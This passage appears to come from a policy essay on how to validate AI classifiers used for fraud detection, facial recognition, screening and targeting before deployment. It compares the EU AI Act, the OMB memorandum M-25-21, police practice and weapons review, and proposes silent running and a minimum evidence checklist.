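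Outside assessment is limited too. The Act's list of tasks for independent assessment bodies includes medical devices and other products, but biometric systems are the only stand-alone use on it. Most other developers assess their own systems. The Act does not class software for detecting financial fraud as high-risk, and it excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

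### US federal rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that police facial recognition, risk assessments of suspects and fraud detection in government services are high-impact.

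Before deploying a system for such uses, an agency must test it in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" and write an impact assessment that compares it with the existing process. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system must examine that assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance and offer people a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't meet the minimum practices must stop using the system.

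The OMB rule is stronger than the European one in that it contains an order to stop and is already in force. But it doesn't mention precision, prevalence or unflagged cases, and the reviewer checks a document and need not check any flags. The minimum practices don't apply to limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them where they would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

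Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and compliance has been uneven. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required entries for 90 deployed uses. NASA had not completed the independent review of its one high-impact system. The Department of Energy had reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update.

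Homeland Security's agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against government records. DHS AI Explorer's *US Department of Homeland Security*, an unofficial copy of the department's inventory, gives 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation and lists its pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". This may not have broken the rule, because the deadline was almost a year away, but testing that is unfinished when agents start using the app doesn't count as pre-deployment testing. FedScoop reports that the department later removed the risk-management entries for another high-impact use.

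### Police and military standards

Police forces have tended to set their own standards for facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police has used a limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. In the year to September 2025, the force would have met that limit even if every alert had been false (far fewer were), so the limit offered almost no protection to the people officers stopped.

In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the English Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty, partly because it had never checked, either itself or through an independent party, whether its software was biased by race or sex. The ruling supports independent testing, and police later commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory. But it concerns differences between groups, so a system with equally poor precision for everyone could satisfy it.

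The AI Act will require two people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may well make the same mistake. In the United States, Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* counts nine deployed high-impact uses, including facial recognition, in the FBI's 2025 inventory and finds the public documentation thin.

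Military review and testing rules are written for weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Each state does its own review and need not publish it, and neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol. A Pentagon directive, reissued in 2023, requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous weapons. Software that only produces a list of people for officers to act on may fall outside both rules because it does not fire a weapon.

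OMB lists attacks that could injure people among its presumed high-impact uses, but its exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems exclude most targeting software. Agencies also face political pressure to move faster. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports a June 2026 presidential directive that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies.

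| | Precision at field prevalence | Checks of unflagged cases | Independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK test-set principles | Yes | Yes, through follow-up | Independent data, but no outside tester |
| EU AI Act | No | No | For biometric systems and some products |
| OMB memorandum | Not named | No | A reviewer inside the agency |
| Metropolitan Police ceiling | No, it counts errors per face | No | No |
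| Article 36 weapons review | No | No | No |

### Evidence before use, or evidence from use

Screening committees want independent evidence before a programme starts. The UK National Screening Committee's *Five things you should know about the UK NSC* (2021) explains that the committee often recommends against new programmes because the evidence cannot support them, and that a refusal often encourages researchers to produce the missing evidence. A company has less reason to pay for a trial once its product is on sale.

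Those who want faster adoption argue that only deployment can produce evidence from the field. They have a point, because results from earlier tests often don't hold up in use, as happened with the breast cancer algorithm at Duke and with Essex Police's facial recognition. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes adding an AI system from Kheiron, the company that employed several of the researchers, to ordinary double reading, first at one centre, then at several and finally in full live use. Doctors reviewed again the mammograms that only the AI had flagged, and found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 cases.

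This design limited the risk to patients because two radiologists still read every mammogram, so no woman lost care she would otherwise have had. Human review followed by further tests could settle whether the AI's extra flags were right. The design supports phased use where a flag leads only to another look, but it gives little support for learning from live use where a flag leads directly to an arrest or a strike.

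Delay can also do harm. If the lower and upper figures from Ng and colleagues hold elsewhere, a programme that screens a million women a year and waits one more year would miss between 700 and 1,600 cancers that it could have found earlier. Some of those cancers would be harmless or would surface soon anyway, but others would be harmful and go undetected for longer. OMB requires impact assessments to cover the effects of not using AI as well as of using it.

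According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) concluded that software for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting its output. Agencies then do not have to test the software before deployment. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued in August 2026 that agencies' failure to adopt AI may be harming the efficiency and quality of hiring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that such a tool can still strongly influence who gets the job.

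OPM's condition is reasonable, but it is doubtful that officials will meet it in practice, because radiologists and other reviewers followed wrong suggestions in the experiments. An agency that relies on independent review should therefore test it by inserting recommendations known to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the officials reject.

The fairest argument for adopting a classifier is that the alternative is usually a human process that also makes errors. Few organisations know the precision of their human investigators. Human reviewers may also be less independent of each other than they appear. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* reports that at some British screening centres the second reader of a mammogram can see the first reader's opinion. Holding software to a standard that nobody has ever applied to people could therefore leave a worse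 process in place.

A comparison between a classifier and human investigators has to include the number of accusations each makes as well as their precision. Suppose investigators accuse 1,000 people of fraud a year and 40 percent of the accusations are correct, while a classifier accuses 10,000 and 60 percent are correct. The classifier is more precise, but wrongful accusations rise from 600 to 4,000 a year. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the accused and on what the extra 5,600 correct accusations are worth. The same blinded reviewers also need to judge both processes against the same reference standard, or the comparison will favour whichever was checked less strictly.

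### Silent running

Silent running provides field evidence without anyone acting on the flags. The system scores real cases as they arrive, at the planned threshold, and stores its flags where the staff who handle those cases cannot see them, so the existing process continues unchanged. Evaluators later compare the stored flags with what happened, or verify a random sample.

Running the classifier silently before deployment tests it at the true prevalence and on real data, including data from broken sensors and badly filled-in forms, which test sets often leave out. It can also reveal outcomes that would be hidden once staff acted on the classifier's flags. Suppose a bank runs a new fraud classifier silently for a month and it flags 2,000 payments. The bank's existing checks independently block 300 of these. The other 1,700 go through, and 510 turn out to be fraudulent. Precision is then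 between 25.5 percent, if none of the blocked payments was fraudulent, and 40.5 percent, if all were. If the classifier had blocked payments from the first day, the bank would have seen none of these outcomes.

Silent running doesn't show how staff will behave when they see the flags. It may also miss seasonal effects, so a month of silent gunshot alerts in March would be weak evidence of precision on New Year's Eve. Human decisions can still hide outcomes, as they do when judges detain defendants. Silent running also can't supply a reference standard where none exists. An army that ran a targeting system silently would still need another way to establish which of the people it flagged belonged to an armed group.

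Testing a classifier without acting on its flags means that some correct flags get no follow-up, which is hard to defend if a flag may be a tumour. Evaluators can reduce this harm by having a separate team promptly verify a random sample of flags and pass on every confirmed case. The estimate of precision stays unbiased because the sample is random. Patients outside the sample are no worse off than they would have been without the software, though some people will find this an inadequate justification once the software exists.

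Neither the AI Act nor OMB requires a silent run. The Act comes closest in Article 60, which covers testing in real-world conditions. If asking for consent would prevent a law enforcement system from being tested, the test must have no negative effect on the people involved, which in practice rules out acting against them because of a flag. Testers must delete the personal data after the test, so they would have to verify the flags before deleting it. By contrast, OMB's exemption for pilots lets an agency act on flags from a system that has not gone through the minimum practices.

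### A minimum evidence list

No rule in the table above sets a minimum precision, and no single number would suit both a second look at a mammogram and an arrest. A rough minimum follows from the stakes. If acting on a correct flag does an amount of good B, and acting on a wrong one does an amount of harm H, then acting does more good than harm on average only if:

precision > H ÷ (H + B)

Unless an operator sets a minimum precision, no validation result can count as a failure. The minimum depends on how the harm of a wrong action compares with the benefit of a correct one. If wrongly blocking a payment does the equivalent of €20 of harm to a customer and correctly blocking one saves €200, a precision of about 9 percent is enough. If a wrongful detention is nine times as bad as a justified one is good, the minimum is 90 percent. Some people will refuse to apply such a formula to killing,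 and the law of war requires a judgement about each target, so a high average precision would not be sufficient there.

The list below combines the strictest relevant parts of the existing rules. The table shows where a rule supports an item only in part.

| Evidence before deployment | Existing support | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A written definition of a true case, and a way to verify one without the classifier's output | STARD-AI, as a duty to report; UK screening criteria, which want an agreed policy for investigating positives | Nobody can verify flags, or independent reviewers often disagree |
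| A threshold and a minimum precision, both fixed in advance | UK criteria and AI Act for the threshold; AI Act in general terms for the minimum | The operator lowers the threshold after the check without repeating it |
| Precision in a random sample of flags from the population where the system will run | UK test-set principles and targeted screening criteria | The lower confidence limit is below the minimum when unresolved flags count as wrong |
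| A random sample or follow-up of unflagged cases | UK test-set principles | The system misses more than the operator said it could tolerate |
| Reviewers who are blinded and have no stake in the result | STARD-AI asks only for disclosure; OMB wants an uninvolved reviewer; *Bridges* supports independent checks for bias | The only reviewers saw the flags, or work for the vendor or the unit that wants the system |
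| A comparison with the existing process, including the total number of wrong flags | OMB's impact assessment; UK test-set principles | Total harm rises without a benefit large enough to justify it |
| A silent run in the field | Article 60 of the AI Act, in part | Precision falls below the minimum, or nobody can explain a large gap from earlier tests |
| A randomised trial, where one is feasible and ethical | UK screening criteria | The trial finds no benefit, or harm that outweighs it |
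| A funded plan to keep sampling flags, and a named person who can switch the system off | UK screening criteria and OMB for monitoring; OMB for the duty to stop | There is no budget or nobody has the authority |

The items about independent reviewers and silent running have the weakest support in existing rules. However, reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen flags and storing some weeks of output would cost little compared with most government software contracts, whereas a randomised trial can take years. An agency could therefore reasonably cite cost as a reason for not running a trial, but it would have little excuse on those grounds for not reviewing a sample.

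Whether a system passes validation can depend on how unresolved flags are counted. Suppose an operator has promised a precision above 90 percent. Reviewers check 400 random flags, confirm 360, reject 28 and cannot settle 12. If the operator leaves out the 12, precision is 93 percent, which is enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it exceeds 90. If the 12 count as wrong, precision is exactly 90 percent in the sample and the system fails. The operator can then investigate the 12 further or draw a new sample of a size fixed in advance, but should not deploy the system in the meantime.
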